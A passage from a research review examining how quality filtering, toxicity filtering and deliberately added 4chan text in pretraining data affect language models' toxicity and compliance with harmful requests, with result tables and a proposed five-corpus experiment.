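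The researchers then trained a model only on text with a safety score of 0, which excludes even mild profanity. They gave both models the same instruction training, including examples of refusals, and then fine-tuned them on school maths problems. Harmless fine-tuning of this kind often weakens earlier safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards, with each row adding to the one above it from the third row on:

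| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw mixture | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus safer rewrites of unsafe pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus examples of refusals | 25.1% | Not reported separately |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Removing all the unsafe text made the model five percentage points more compliant with harmful requests. The paper suggests that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but the difference is small, and the model went through two rounds of fine-tuning between training on the filtered data and the test. The larger improvements came from adding text about harm that showed the model how to handle it.

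The filter had almost no effect on benchmark scores, unlike the toxicity filters in Longpre and colleagues' experiments. Perhaps the unsafe pages in an already educational corpus contained little useful information, but the models and benchmarks differ too much between the two studies to be sure.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* includes a more controlled test of removal. Two 3-billion-parameter models processed the same 500 billion tokens in the same order, but only one was trained to predict the documents flagged as harmful. After the same later training, both were easier to manipulate into harmful answers than the models that had also learned from short moral reflections. However, the experiment was a poor test of removing harmful text, because the audit described earlier found that most of the flagged documents it sampled were not harmful.

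### Adding toxic text on purpose

Toxic text that survives a quality filter might be useful if developers later train the model to avoid toxic output. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding 4chan posts to a fixed amount of C4. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the training data, and the researchers trained two models of about 1 billion parameters at each level.

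More 4chan text generally made the untreated models more toxic, but it made the toxicity easier to reduce. The table gives average toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts:

| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 29.7 | 13.0 |
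| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Preference training uses pairs of better and worse answers. Steering finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity away from it as the model writes. The researchers think this works better when the model has seen enough toxic text to represent toxicity separately from other ideas. In a very small network with more features than dimensions, they found that rare features overlapped more with others. In the larger models, simple classifiers reading the internal activity recognised toxic text about one percentage point more accurately when the models had been trained with 25% 4chan.

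Strong steering did a lot of damage, raising perplexity on ordinary web text from about 14 to 25 for the 4chan model and from 13 to 18 for the model trained only on C4. The preference-training result is more persuasive because the two models had almost the same perplexity afterwards. The benefit also had a limit, as the score after preference training rose to 16.0 with 20% 4chan data.

These results don't mean that developers should add 4chan to an ordinary web corpus. C4 has unusually little toxic text, and a corpus such as FineWeb may already contain enough. The researchers also added the posts to C4 without removing any of its text, so the 4chan models trained on more text. A control model trained on C4 plus the same amount of harmless forum text would show how much of the benefit came from toxicity.

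### FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM

A limited search found no 2026 study that trained otherwise identical models on FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM and compared their toxic output before safety training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) mentions that educational filtering correlates with lower toxicity, but its experiments test when to add safety data. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) tests strict quality filters on German text but leaves toxicity benchmarks to future work. It warns that even aggressive filtering may not remove all problematic content.

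Some developers already rely on educational filtering in place of a toxicity filter. *Apertus* (2025) describes a multilingual model whose developers applied a toxicity filter to other web data but exempted FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, the part of DCLM that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly. They reasoned that the classifier's educational prompt had already filtered both. This is reasonable for pornography, since the classifier removes nearly all adult text, but less safe for misinformation and dangerous technical text, which can look educational. The exemption also covered the looser version of FineWeb-Edu, in which Altemir Marinas and colleagues found vaccine misinformation.

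Comparing the published corpora would be a useful start, but it couldn't show why one model was more toxic than another. FineWeb-Edu differs from FineWeb in size and subject matter as well as toxicity, and DCLM also comes from a different pipeline.

### How to separate the effects

Quality filtering can change a model's toxicity by removing toxic pages, by changing the mix of subjects and styles, or by leaving less text to train on. Existing experiments usually control for only some of these effects.

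The amount of text is the easiest thing to control for. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) does this in one of its comparisons by replacing toxic passages with clean ones. But if the replacements are about different subjects, the mix of subjects still changes. Ignoring flagged documents during training, as in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, leaves the other documents unchanged, but the model still misses whatever else it would have learned from the flagged ones.

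A more complete experiment would start with one pool of web pages and build five corpora with the same number of tokens:

| Corpus | Contents |
|---|---|
| A | Random pages |
| B | Random pages, with subjects and formats in the same proportions as C |
| C | Pages the quality filter keeps |
| D | C, with toxic pages replaced by harmless ones of the same subject, format and length |
| E | A, with toxic pages replaced in the same way |

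Comparing A with B would show the effect of the mix of subjects and formats, and comparing B with C would show the effect of which documents the filter keeps within each subject and format. Comparing C with D would show how much a safety filter adds after quality filtering. If quality filtering had already removed most of the toxic text, D would be only slightly less toxic than C, even though E was much less toxic than A.

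Researchers could measure the effect of having less text by training one more model on the whole pool for the same number of steps. Small models may understate this effect, since larger models gained an advantage from unfiltered text in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*.

Another approach is to trace a model's behaviour back to particular training examples. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) scored fine-tuning examples by whether they would change a model in the same direction as unsafe answers. Removing the 20% with the highest scores reduced the success of one automated attack by up to 22%. The removed examples included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic told as stories, which a toxicity detector would probably not flag. If the method also worked for pretraining, it could show whether toxic output comes mainly from flagged pages or from text that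 looks harmless.

Any such experiment would need several training runs per corpus, because Longpre and colleagues' quality-filtered models often differed from each other by no more than their two baselines did. Researchers should also use one detector to choose the pages and another to grade the output.
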